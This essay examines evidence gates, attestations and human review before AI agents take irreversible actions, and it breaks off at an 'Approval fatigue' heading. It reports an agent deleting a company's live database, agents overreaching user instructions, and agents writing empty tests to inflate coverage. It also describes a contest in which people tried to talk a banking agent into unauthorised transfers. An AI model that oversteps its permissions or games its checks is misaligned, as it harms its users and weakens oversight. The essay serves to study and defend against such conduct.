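# Evidence required before irreversible AI actions, and who can be trusted to supply it

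## Irreversible actions and the evidence for them

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as sending an email, running code, editing a database or releasing a payment. Suppose an agent in a manufacturer's accounts department proposes to pay $240,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed last week. The invoice is genuine and the amount is right. The payment is routine if the new account belongs to the supplier, but if it belongs to a thief who got into the supplier's email, the money may be gone before anybody notices.

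A condition is a fact that must be true for a particular action to be safe. This payment has several, and the one in doubt is that the account belongs to the supplier. Evidence is a record or statement that somebody offers to show that a condition holds, and its source is the person, organisation or system whose record or statement it is. So far the agent has only an email with the new details, whose source is whoever controls the supplier's mailbox. The bank that holds the account could supply a better statement. Or a clerk could call the supplier, on a number the company had on file before the change, and ask whether the account is theirs. The clerk would then be a verifier, which is a source whose task is to check somebody else's claim.

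A gate is a mechanism that blocks the payment until the required evidence arrives. A reviewer is a person or AI model that looks at the proposed payment as a whole and approves or blocks it. Either can make a false approval, which lets the money go to the thief, or a false refusal, which withholds it from the honest supplier. False refusals also do harm, because a supplier who is owed $240,000 may stop delivering. A gate that never opened would make no false approvals, but it would be useless because it would block every legitimate payment.

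Thieves redirect payments this way often enough that the FBI counts the crime separately, as business email compromise. The criminal takes over or imitates a business email account and gets money sent somewhere new. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion in losses for the year, or about $123,000 per complaint.

In 2025, the City of Baltimore lost money to a similar fraud that involved no AI agent. A fraudster gained access to a vendor's account on the city's payment platform. CBS News, citing the inspector general's findings, reported that the fraudster submitted fake voided checks with requests to change the vendor's bank account. Two employees approved the change, and the department's rules did not require anyone to phone the vendor. The city then sent $803,384.44 on February 21 and $721,236.60 on March 10. It had documents and approvals, but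 no evidence from a source the fraudster could not influence. If both employees relied on the same forged papers, the second approval probably added little. The forged papers would then be a common cause, which is a single fault that makes two or more sources wrong together.

### What makes an action irreversible

Baltimore got one of the two payments back. The fraudster's bank noticed suspicious activity in March, and The Baltimore Banner reported that the second payment was reversed after the account was frozen, but the fraudster had already cashed the first. The payments went to the same account seventeen days apart, and the city did not control which one could be reversed.

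An irreversible action is one whose effects the people responsible for it cannot reverse with acceptable effort or expense. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for restoring the earlier state, and an action is irreversible if any one of them is not met. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or system that acted must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

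A deleted file can be restored as it was if its owner has a backup and can reach it, and nobody outside need ever know. Without a backup, the deletion is irreversible because there is no record to restore from. A sent email that has been read is irreversible for a different reason. The sender still has a copy and may even be able to delete the message from a shared server, but neither removes what the recipient has learned from reading it.

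A payer usually lacks the power to reverse a payment. The payer's books show to the cent what the balance was before, but the money is now in an account at another bank. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* says that in cases that qualify, an FBI team sends the transaction details to the recipient's bank and asks it to freeze the account. In 2025, the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the security news site Security Point Break (2026). These figures cover only the cases the team took on, so an ordinary victim's chances may well be worse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a scheme for grading what agents in finance may do, lists moving funds as irreversible. This ignores the money that does get frozen, but it is the right assumption for planning, because when the agent releases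 the $240,000, nobody at the manufacturer can know whether a freeze would come in time.

A supplier the victim has not thought about may also be able to restore what was lost. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jacobs (2026) reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave the account of Railway, which hosted the database. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the agent had used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate and customers could not undo it. Railway nevertheless recovered the data,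 which Tom's Hardware also reported; it keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. PocketOS could not have reversed the deletion by itself. A customer deciding whether to give an agent access to a database should count only the recovery it knows it can get.

The words "at acceptable cost" matter too. Before the recovery, the founder of PocketOS was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. With enough labour he might have restored much of the data from the lost months, but few people would call a deletion reversible for that reason. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, similarly calls an action irreversible if no compensation for it exists or if the cost of compensation is prohibitive. Some cases remain unclear because a cost that would ruin one company may be manageable for another.

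*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on what the tool does and what a rollback would take in practice, whoever authorised it. A finance director's signature on the $240,000 may make a mistake less likely, but it does not make the money easier to retrieve. The action's name does not establish whether it is reversible, either.

Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box but Safari did not, and all three lost text in a richer editor. Whether closing a tab could be undone therefore depended on the browser and the type of text box.

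Irreversibility is also separate from severity. If an agent emails a customer the wrong opening hours, nobody can take the email back, but the mistake hardly matters. Locking 4,000 employees out of their accounts causes serious trouble, even if an administrator can restore every account by noon. Waghmare and Sufi distinguish the two for this reason, and warn that an action that can be compensated can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. The case for demanding evidence beforehand is strongest when an action is both irreversible and severe, like the supplier payment.

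The definition covers some decisions that people make about AI systems as well as the actions that agents take. For example, a developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Once strangers have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them. But this decision needs a different sort of evidence from an agent's routine actions. An accounts agent may make hundreds of payments a week, each depending on narrow facts that a bank or warehouse already has on record. A developer publishes weights far less often and can spend months preparing. The main condition for publishing is that nobody will be able to do grave harm with the model. This depends on what strangers will do in future, so existing records cannot confirm it.

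### How common irreversible actions are

Most agent actions appear to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (requests by a model to use a tool) from customers who build products on Anthropic's Claude models. Only 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

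If 0.8% is about right, a company could demand evidence for every irreversible action and interrupt only one call in 125. But this estimate is uncertain. Claude classified each call from its context, and privacy constraints kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Where they could validate the results, Claude had sometimes seen human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. The data come from one provider and cover a few months around the turn of the year. Some of the calls may have been tests. Anthropic could not tell, for instance, whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place.

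The sampling method matters at least as much. Anthropic counted calls rather than deployments, and nearly half of the calls were software engineering. A coding agent that edits files 300 times counts 300 times as much as an agent that makes one payment, which probably lowers the share of irreversible calls. A company whose agents pay invoices all day should expect a far higher share. The 80% and 73% figures describe the whole sample, so we can't tell from them how many of the 8,000 irreversible calls had a safeguard or a human involved.

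Careful raters disagree about which actions count as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to compile a registry of 536 tools that agents can use, and labelled 115 of them (21.5%) irreversible. This is a share of the available tools, not of the calls agents make, so it does not contradict Anthropic's figure. When Sufi rated a sample of the tools, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were closer to irreversible than the draft's. Much of the difference came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

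### What a digital signature adds

Evidence for the supplier payment may reach the gate through the agent, and the agent, or somebody who has tricked it, could alter or invent that evidence. Digital signatures guard against this. A source holds two linked numbers, a private key it keeps secret and a public key it shares freely. Software combines the private key with the exact text of a record to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since.

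An attestation is a source's signed statement that a condition holds for one particular action. In the design from *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026), the signed text includes an identifier for the action and an expiry time. Suppose a bank attests that a new account belongs to a supplier, for one payment and until five o'clock today. A thief then cannot swap in another account number, and nobody can reuse the statement for next month's invoice.

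The signature proves who signed the statement but, as Salfeld-Nebgen grants, not that the statement is true. If the thief had opened the account in the supplier's name with forged company papers, the bank would have signed in good faith, every check on the signature would have succeeded, and the $240,000 would have gone to the thief. A stolen private key would have the same result.

### Four views and four questions

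There are four main views of what should happen before an irreversible action goes ahead. Salfeld-Nebgen argues that independent records should settle each condition, and that a gate should block the action until every required source has attested to the fact it is in a position to know. Others want a reviewer to judge the action as a whole, because a payment can meet every written condition and still make no sense. A third group wants the developer to make a safety case before the agent handles any money. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Some engineers would rather avoid the need for prior evidence by making actions reversible, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour delay to every deletion, or by keeping them small or forbidding them.

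A company can combine these, and Salfeld-Nebgen himself recommends human review for unusual cases. The disagreement is over which of them should carry the weight, and it turns on four questions:

- Can anyone list the conditions in advance, or will the one that matters be missing from the list?
- What does a source's record prove: that the account belongs to the supplier, or only that a bank's files say so?
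- How much evidence is enough, and what does a second source add if it may have relied on the same forged form as the first?
- Who should choose, pay and check the verifiers, when the party that wants the action to go ahead is often the one that hires them?

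## The view that independent records should settle each condition

To prescribe a controlled drug, such as a strong opioid, a doctor in the United States needs a verified patient record, a check that the drug won't interact dangerously with others the patient takes, and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the agency that controls such drugs. A separate authority vouches for each, and nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning. Salfeld-Nebgen wants to treat AI agents the same way. An agent would plan however it liked, and the gate would require attestations only for certain high-risk actions.

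The best argument for using independent records is that the agent and its monitors often cannot see the deciding fact. Software that monitors an agent's tool calls has access to the tool's name, the parameters and the response, so a $240,000 payment looks the same whether the account belongs to the supplier or to a thief. Reading the agent's reasoning would not help much, because an honest and careful agent could believe the thief's email. The bank that holds the account has the owner's name on file, so the gate should check with the bank.

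There is also less to check at the point of action. In ordinary software, permission attaches to a known user or a particular transaction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that with an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents, other agents and model-written parameters may all come between the original request and the action. Anyone who tried to check all of these would have to understand them, and start again whenever the company changed its model, whereas the conditions for a safe payment stay the same whichever model proposes it.

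The medical precedent supports only part of the proposal. A DEA registration is a fact about the doctor, not the prescription. The doctor also has years of training, a licence to lose and duties that a court can enforce. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that such accountability matters when people delegate work to software. Others can question and punish a human colleague who signs off on a change, whereas an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone designs the system to assign responsibility. Hospitals and regulators check doctors as well as prescriptions, so their long experience provides little evidence of how well checks on actions alone would work.

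### From a declared intent to a logged decision

Salfeld-Nebgen's main example is an agent that has finished a new software feature and is trying to release it to a live service. The agent has no password or key that would let it do this by itself. It tells the gate which action it intends to take, and the gate returns a random identifier and a list of the attestations required. A release requires one attestation each from the system that runs the automated tests, the system that records code reviews and a security scanner.

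The agent then asks each source for a record. The test system, for instance, returns a record that the tests passed with 94.2% coverage, meaning they ran 94.2% of the code. The record also contains the source's name, the identifier and an expiry time, and the test system signs the whole record. The agent can only deliver the record or lose it, because the signature would expose any change.

The gate checks that the agent has delivered all three records, that each signature matches a public key the source registered in advance, that each record carries the identifier for this release, and that no record has expired. If any check fails, the gate stops the release. If all four pass, it applies a fixed rule to the facts in the records. The rule involves no language model, so the same facts always produce the same decision and nobody can change the decision by arguing. If the rule permits the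 release, the gate either carries it out or gives the agent a signed token valid only for that release.

The gate then adds the decision and the evidence to a log. Each entry includes a fingerprint computed from earlier entries, so altering an old entry makes the later ones inconsistent. Somebody who controlled the whole log could still rewrite all of it without detection, unless an outsider kept a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the log is intact, an auditor can recheck the signatures and run the rule again without relying on the company's account.

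A completed action also produces a signed receipt, which the rule for a later action can require. Salfeld-Nebgen uses this in his second example, an AI agent that prescribes controlled drugs. The evidence comes from the patient-record system, a drug-interaction service and a check on the DEA licence. The interaction check must be clear, the licence must be valid and cover the drug's class, and the patient must be at least 18. If the patient has transferred from another provider, the gate also requires the receipt showing that the earlier medical records were released. As written, this rule refuses every prescription for a child. That may be deliberate, but in a children's hospital it would wrongly refuse almost every prescription.

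### The rule for a software release

The rule for the software release has six conditions. The tests must have passed, coverage must be at least 80%, the code must have at least two approvals, no review comment may remain unresolved, and the scanner must have found no critical and no high-severity vulnerabilities. A release with 94.2% coverage, two approvals and a clean scan would still fail if one reviewer had left an unresolved comment about a variable name.

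Salfeld-Nebgen gives no argument for these thresholds. The rule stops a release with 79.9% coverage and allows one with 80%, even if the untested code draws a help page in the first and handles payments in the second. Coverage also measures only which code the tests run, and a test can run code without detecting that its result is wrong. The numbers only illustrate the mechanism, so this is no objection to the mechanism itself. But a company that adopted the rule would need its own reasons for choosing 80%, perhaps based on how often its past releases failed at different levels of coverage.

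The condition about approvals has a different problem, because reviewing code takes judgement and the rule reduces that judgement to a count. The review system's records show that two people clicked "approve", but not whether they read the code or each relied on the other to read it. Baltimore's payments department also had two approvals. A gate like this still depends on human judgement, but at an earlier stage.

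The example as Salfeld-Nebgen prints it has a further gap. The test system signs its name, the identifier, the expiry time and the results, but the record doesn't include the version of the code it tested. If the agent sent one version to the test system and a slightly different one to the reviewers under the same identifier, all the signatures would be genuine and all the identifiers would match. The sources could prevent this by looking up which version the identifier covers, or by signing a fingerprint of the code along with the results.

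He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, make this kind of matching explicit for changes to cloud computing systems. In their design, an approval names the operation, its target and its exact parameters. A broker is the only software on the agent's path with the credentials to make the change. It compares the request with the approval before anything happens, so an agent with approval to restart a service can't use that approval to delete a database.

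### Keeping evidence out of the agent's control

The signatures stop an agent from forging a test result, but the agent may have written the tests. It could raise coverage from 60% to 94% by adding tests that run the code but check nothing. The test system would then sign an accurate coverage figure that is no evidence the code works.

Dykstra makes the general point that when an agent writes a patch, generates the tests, summarises the results and certifies that they are sufficient, the evidence amounts to the agent vouching for itself. Such evidence can be misleading even if the agent is not deceitful. An agent that has misunderstood the fault it is fixing will probably write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and they will pass.

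Dykstra proposes separating the system that evaluates a claim from the workflow that produced it. A company could run the agent's patch against a test suite that was written before the agent started work and that the agent can't edit. It could also deny the agent access to the approval rules and the settings that control what gets logged. For riskier changes, it could have a separate person or tool try to show that the patch fails. A second AI model adds little if it has the same prompts, tools and data as the first, because it is likely to make the same mistakes.

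For the release rule, this means the gate should check who wrote the tests. The rule might require 80% coverage from tests the agent did not write, or a person's approval for any change to the tests. Either would reduce the benefit of having the agent write tests, which is one of the more useful things a coding agent does. Dykstra accepts that the separation need not be perfect, and thinks it should be stronger where the action has more serious consequences. He supports this with reasoning and worked scenarios rather than an experiment, so how much separation is enough remains unknown.

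The supplier payment is an easier case. The agent did not open the bank account and has no access to the bank's files, so the bank's record is already independent of it. Evidence from outside the company often has this advantage over evidence about the agent's own work.

### The gap between checking and acting

A fact can change between a source's check and the action. For example, a regulator may revoke a licence or a researcher may report a new vulnerability. Salfeld-Nebgen's expiry times limit this gap. If the test system's record expires five minutes after the check, the gate can't act on a result more than five minutes old.

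How much a shorter expiry time helps depends on how facts change. Suppose a fact becomes false at random, once every 1,000 days on average. The chance of this happening is about 1 in 288,000 in a given five minutes and about 1 in 1,000 in a given day, so shortening the expiry time reduces the risk almost in proportion. But an attacker can choose when to act. If a release fetches the latest version of an outside software package, someone who controls the package can wait for the security scan to finish and then publish a malicious version, and five minutes may be enough time to do so.

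Short expiry times also cause false refusals. A clerk may need a day to reach the supplier by phone, while the bank's attestation lasts only minutes, so the agent would have to wait for the clerk before asking the bank. If two slow sources both issued short-lived records, the agent might never hold both while they were valid, and the gate would block a safe payment.

Salfeld-Nebgen says that expiry leaves the risk "bounded, not eliminated", and suggests checking again, immediately before the action, any facts that can change abruptly. He and Yu built a broker that does such a check by comparing the system's current state with its state at the time of approval. The broker also reads a counter that the company can advance to cancel every outstanding approval at once. The prototype fetched the counter every five seconds, and a cancelled approval remained usable for 2.6 seconds on average and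 5.2 seconds at most. If the broker lost contact with the counter, it refused all requests once its last reading was five seconds old.

Even then, He and Yu acknowledge that a cloud provider may report an out-of-date state to the broker. The broker's temporary credentials from Amazon's cloud service also last at least 15 minutes, so they remain valid after the check, although other controls restrict their use. The comparison can also be too strict. When the researchers tolerated no change, the broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload because of background changes. The simulated changes included edits to descriptions and tags, which would rarely make an action dangerous.

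The gap closes only when the system that holds the fact also carries out the action, in a single step. A database can do this for its own records by refusing a change if the record differs from the one the agent last read, but not for facts held in a bank's files or a regulator's register. A company can still measure the gap for those facts. Dykstra proposes that auditors deliberately change something, such as a software package, and time how long the system takes to detect that its earlier evidence no longer applies. The 5.2 seconds reported by He and Yu is a measurement of this kind, but only for cancellations that the company itself announces.

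### Actions that no rule covers

Salfeld-Nebgen's gate refuses by default, but only when the action is one the company has put under its control. His design does nothing about an action that nobody thought to designate. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a gate that treats such actions differently. It compares every proposed action that could have effects outside the agent with a set of rules, each of which says allow, review or deny, and reaches its decision as follows:

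- **Deny** if any matching rule says deny.
- **Review** if no matching rule says deny, but a matching rule says review, required evidence is missing, or no rule matches at all.
- **Allow** in every other case.

An unfamiliar action therefore goes to a person. The order of the rules makes no difference, and adding a permissive rule cannot override a prohibition. If an agent proposes to send secret data outside the company, and one rule forbids this while another requires human review, the action is denied.

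The two designs also differ on software releases. Under Salfeld-Nebgen's rule, a release goes ahead once the six conditions hold. VeriWeave sends it to a person even when the agent supplies an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for reversing the release. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues reason that these documents show that the preparations took place, but not that an accountable person has accepted this release. Salfeld-Nebgen could reply that the two approvals already record acceptance, but they cover only the code, and the release may be badly timed even if the code is sound.

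VeriWeave also accepts evidence other than signed attestations from registered sources. It gives each document a trust score based on features such as its authority, its signature and whether it is current. A document counts if its score passes a threshold and it is of the type the rule requires, so ten weak documents can't replace one missing change approval. The researchers fitted the score to synthetic data and warn against reading it as a probability. So a gate with a fixed decision rule can still depend on a statistical estimate of which evidence to believe.

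Mohsenzadegan and colleagues claim that removing evidence can never produce a new approval, so an agent gains nothing by hiding unfavourable documents. This is true of documents that a rule requires, but it does not seem to be true of documents that contradict them. Suppose one risk assessment approves a data transfer and a later one withdraws the approval. If both are on file, the contradiction should send the transfer to review. If the agent chooses what to submit and leaves out the later one, the gate cannot detect the contradiction and may allow the transfer. To prevent this, the gate would have to fetch the records directly from the systems that hold them, or require the source to confirm that its approval still stands.

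### Gates that use limits or votes

Other designs from 2026 also block an agent's action until a separate mechanism permits it, but they differ in what they accept as grounds for permission.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent a signed "passport" listing the tools it may use and its limits. In the published example, the limits are $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day. The gate compares each tool call with those limits and doesn't check any outside facts. It would stop the $240,000 payment, but it would also stop an honest payment of the same size. If the company raised the limit and listed approved account numbers, the gate would catch the changed account, but someone would still have to decide whether to approve the new number, as they did before the gate was added.

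*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), the companion to their work on the broker, describes a system that collects evidence about the outside world, such as system measurements and incident tickets, but also accepts votes. Automated validators judge whether the evidence justifies a proposed action, and each signs its verdict. In the prototype, two of three validators had to agree, and one that specialised in security could veto the action. High-stakes actions also need signatures from human operators. Even when signed, a validator's vote is not a record in Salfeld-Nebgen's sense, because it is an opinion about what to do rather than a report of a fact on file, such as a bank's statement about who owns an account.

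He and Yu use a score to decide how much scrutiny an action needs:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

Here B is the number of systems and services affected, P the extra privileges required, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of reversing the action and U the uncertainty in the evidence. The Greek letters are weights that the company sets. Because the formula adds the terms, an action can be completely irreversible and still get a low score. A payment to one account affects few systems, needs no new privileges and exposes little data. Unless δ is large, or the company has a separate policy for payments, the $240,000 payment could receive less scrutiny than a firewall change that an administrator can reverse in a minute.

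### What the tests measured

Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept, and its code has been public since May 2026, but he reports no measurements. We therefore don't know how often his gate would wrongly approve or refuse an action, or how long an agent would spend collecting attestations. Tests of the related designs give partial answers.

Uchibeke ran a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest level. At the easiest level, where the gate permitted almost everything, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). At the hardest level, none of 879 did. This is good evidence that persuading the model does not change a fixed rule. But Uchibeke describes the agent at the hardest level as having no capabilities and a spending limit of $0. Even a legitimate transfer could not have passed, so the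 result does not show whether the gate can separate good payments from bad ones. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the software and ran the contest.

The tests of VeriWeave did include actions that the gate should allow. In 60,000 computer-generated cases, the gate gave the expected answer 98.9% of the time and made no false approvals. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge that the expected answers came from the same principles as the gate, so close agreement is unsurprising. Their tests with parts of the design removed are more informative. Without the evidence requirement, 28.7% of all decisions were false approvals. Without the rule that sends unknown actions to review, 12.8% were. These percentages depend on the mix of cases the researchers generated, but they suggest that both parts help prevent false approvals.

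A smaller test used 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian regulations. Two people independently labelled 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny, and agreed on every one. VeriWeave again made no false approvals, but it sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions to review. Gemma 4 31B, a language model given the facts of each scenario, matched the human labels on 146 of the 150 and also made no false approvals. VeriWeave's excess caution seems to come from its rules rather than the software that applies them, since two standard rule engines with equivalent rules also sent 30 acceptable actions to review.

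The absence of false approvals in this test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 70 of the scenarios called for review or denial. A gate that wrongly allowed 4% of such actions would still make no errors on 70 of them about 6% of the time. The scenarios were also invented, and real requests may be harder to classify.

He and Yu tested their broker on 1,000 cases of each of nine kinds of attack or fault, such as a reused approval or a request that did not match its approval. The broker rejected all of them, but it was built to detect these failures, and He and Yu state that it would carry out a harmful action if the earlier stage had approved it. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The broker typically added 28 milliseconds to changes in one cloud system and 137 milliseconds in another, though the paper's conclusion gives 195 for the second. Uchibeke's gate typically took 53 milliseconds.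 These times exclude waiting for a person to review code or telephone a supplier, which would cause most of the delay.

The tests show that software can enforce a stated rule quickly and consistently, even when somebody has fooled the agent. None of them counted the harmful actions a gate let through, or the safe ones it delayed, over months of ordinary use. No one has measured whether the rules and records in these designs are good enough to prevent losses.

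### Choosing the actions and the evidence

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that his design leaves open whether a signed statement is true. He also acknowledges that it can't stop an agent from reaching a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps, and that it enforces whatever rule the company writes, good or bad. Collecting several attestations takes time and engineering work, which he thinks is worthwhile for high-stakes actions but may be excessive for routine ones.

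Somebody must therefore decide which actions need a gate and what evidence each one requires. Salfeld-Nebgen calls this the main open problem and says it remains a question "of judgement and accountability". Dykstra adds that accountable people must set such limits in advance and revisit them as conditions change, rather than let the agent set them while it works. The prescribing example shows how much depends on these choices. Its rule covers drug interactions, the licence, the patient's age and earlier records, but not the dose. An agent could prescribe ten times the right amount with every required attestation, and the gate would let the prescription through.

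## The view that a reviewer should judge the whole action

A pharmacist who received a prescription for ten times the usual dose would probably phone the doctor, even if there were no written rule about doses. Supporters of review want a reviewer to judge an AI agent's irreversible actions in the same way, because a reviewer can refuse an action for a reason that no list contains. Some want this reviewer to be a person who will answer for the result. Others prefer an AI model, because people who must approve hundreds of actions a day tend to stop reading them.

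### What a responsible person adds

A finance manager who sees the $240,000 payment may remember that the supplier's owner complained last month about strange emails, a detail nobody would have put in a rule. She can also hold the payment while a clerk phones the supplier, whereas a gate can only wait for the evidence on its list.

The reviewer also knows what the company intended. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a gate that checked only those three facts would let the agent send the report. The user would refuse if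 she knew the file contained the raw rows, because she remembers telling the agent to send only the totals.

The company can also hold her responsible, which is the advantage Dykstra saw in human colleagues. A manager who would have to explain a $240,000 loss has a reason to check the account. But if the company sends her 300 requests a day and allows ten seconds for each, blaming her for a wrong approval will not improve her later decisions.

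Companies that build agents already use several forms of human review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Operator, an OpenAI agent that acts on websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person, who may change the details of an action before it runs. This makes better use of a reviewer than a yes-or-no button, because someone who spots a wrong account number can correct it.

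### Two people for one biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets an unusually strict requirement for human review of remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. For example, a camera system in a railway station might match faces against a list of wanted people. According to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a seller of compliance software, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

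The requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments may therefore drop the second check where a mistake would do the most harm, since a wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

The requirement is not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 as the new start dates for duties on high-risk systems. The earlier date should apply here because the Act lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use. The later date is for AI built into regulated products.

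Article 14(5) requires its reviewers to judge only part of the action. They confirm that the face belongs to the named person, and somebody else decides whether to arrest him. In Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme, the two reviewers would be two sources for one condition. The article's word "separately" is important because Baltimore's two employees could both approve a change based on the same forged papers. Even when they check separately, two trained people who look at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

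### An approval for one amount and one payee

An approval is worth little if somebody can change the action afterwards. European payment law addresses this for online payments. When a payment provider applies strong authentication, for instance by asking the customer to confirm with a one-time code, Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* sets four requirements:

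- The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code the provider accepts must match the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must void the code.

If the finance manager approves $240,000 to one account and the agent then tries to send $260,000, or to send the $240,000 to a different account, the code no longer works and she has to approve again. The identifier in Salfeld-Nebgen's attestations does a similar job, but the code here prevents a person's consent from being applied to another action.

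The regulation does not specify how to identify the payee, and the European Banking Authority says that an account number can be used. The manager's code may therefore be tied to a number she does not recognize. If the thief's account number was already on the screen when she approved the payment, the code is valid because nothing has changed since. The rule protects against changes made after she approves, but it does not help her decide whether to approve.

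*What proof of human presence must mean*, an opinion piece by Gervais, the founder of a technology firm, proposes the same treatment for AI agents. In his example, an agent asks to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. The approval screen should take the file, the recipient and the access rights from the same description the system will enforce when it sends the file. The agent may explain why it recommends the transfer, but if it changes the recipient after the approval, the system should require a new approval. Gervais suggests testing this by approving a request, altering one detail and checking that the system refuses, then trying to use one approval twice. He grants that no such process can prove that the person understood what she approved.

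### How often people catch a bad request

Several experiments from 2026 measured how well people refuse requests they should refuse. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's stated restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four screens. Those who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55.0% of the bad requests, and those who also saw its exact details approved 43.3%. A third group was also shown the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done, and approved 32.5%. The last group had the same facts as the log, but a sentence above the buttons stated the consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. This group approved 24.2%.

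Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but it is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Better screens also had drawbacks. A typical decision took 33 seconds with the consequence stated and 16 with the short description, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The volunteers were unpaid, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance.

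They also ran a test without people, using only the software that traces where each file's contents came from. The software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions itself, it cut the share of one agent's unsafe actions that took effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. Where a record reveals the violation, it may be better to let software act on the record than to rely on a person to read it. But the two tests used different cases, so their rates are not directly comparable.

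*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For a second group, an AI model handled 8 routine actions and referred the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so people approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that the model had referred to them.

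A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which supporters of human review might take as a sign that people prefer to judge each case when it arises. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the person approved them when asked.

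Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group that approved everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that does little harm. Only 35% let it delete the timesheet. The day was also a simulation, so a wrong approval did no real harm. Yan's figures show how often people let an agent exceed its instructions, whether or not the action would cause damage.

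Programmers who checked finished code did no better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not detect. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't rely on reviewers to report when they are unsure. Skill did help. The six self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results give some support to the AI Act's requirement for competence and training in the task itself.

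The programmers also spent longer on tasks where they found the hidden defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, and the extra time may have helped. A visible failure also seems to have made them more careful, but not for long. They found the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

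### Approval fatigue

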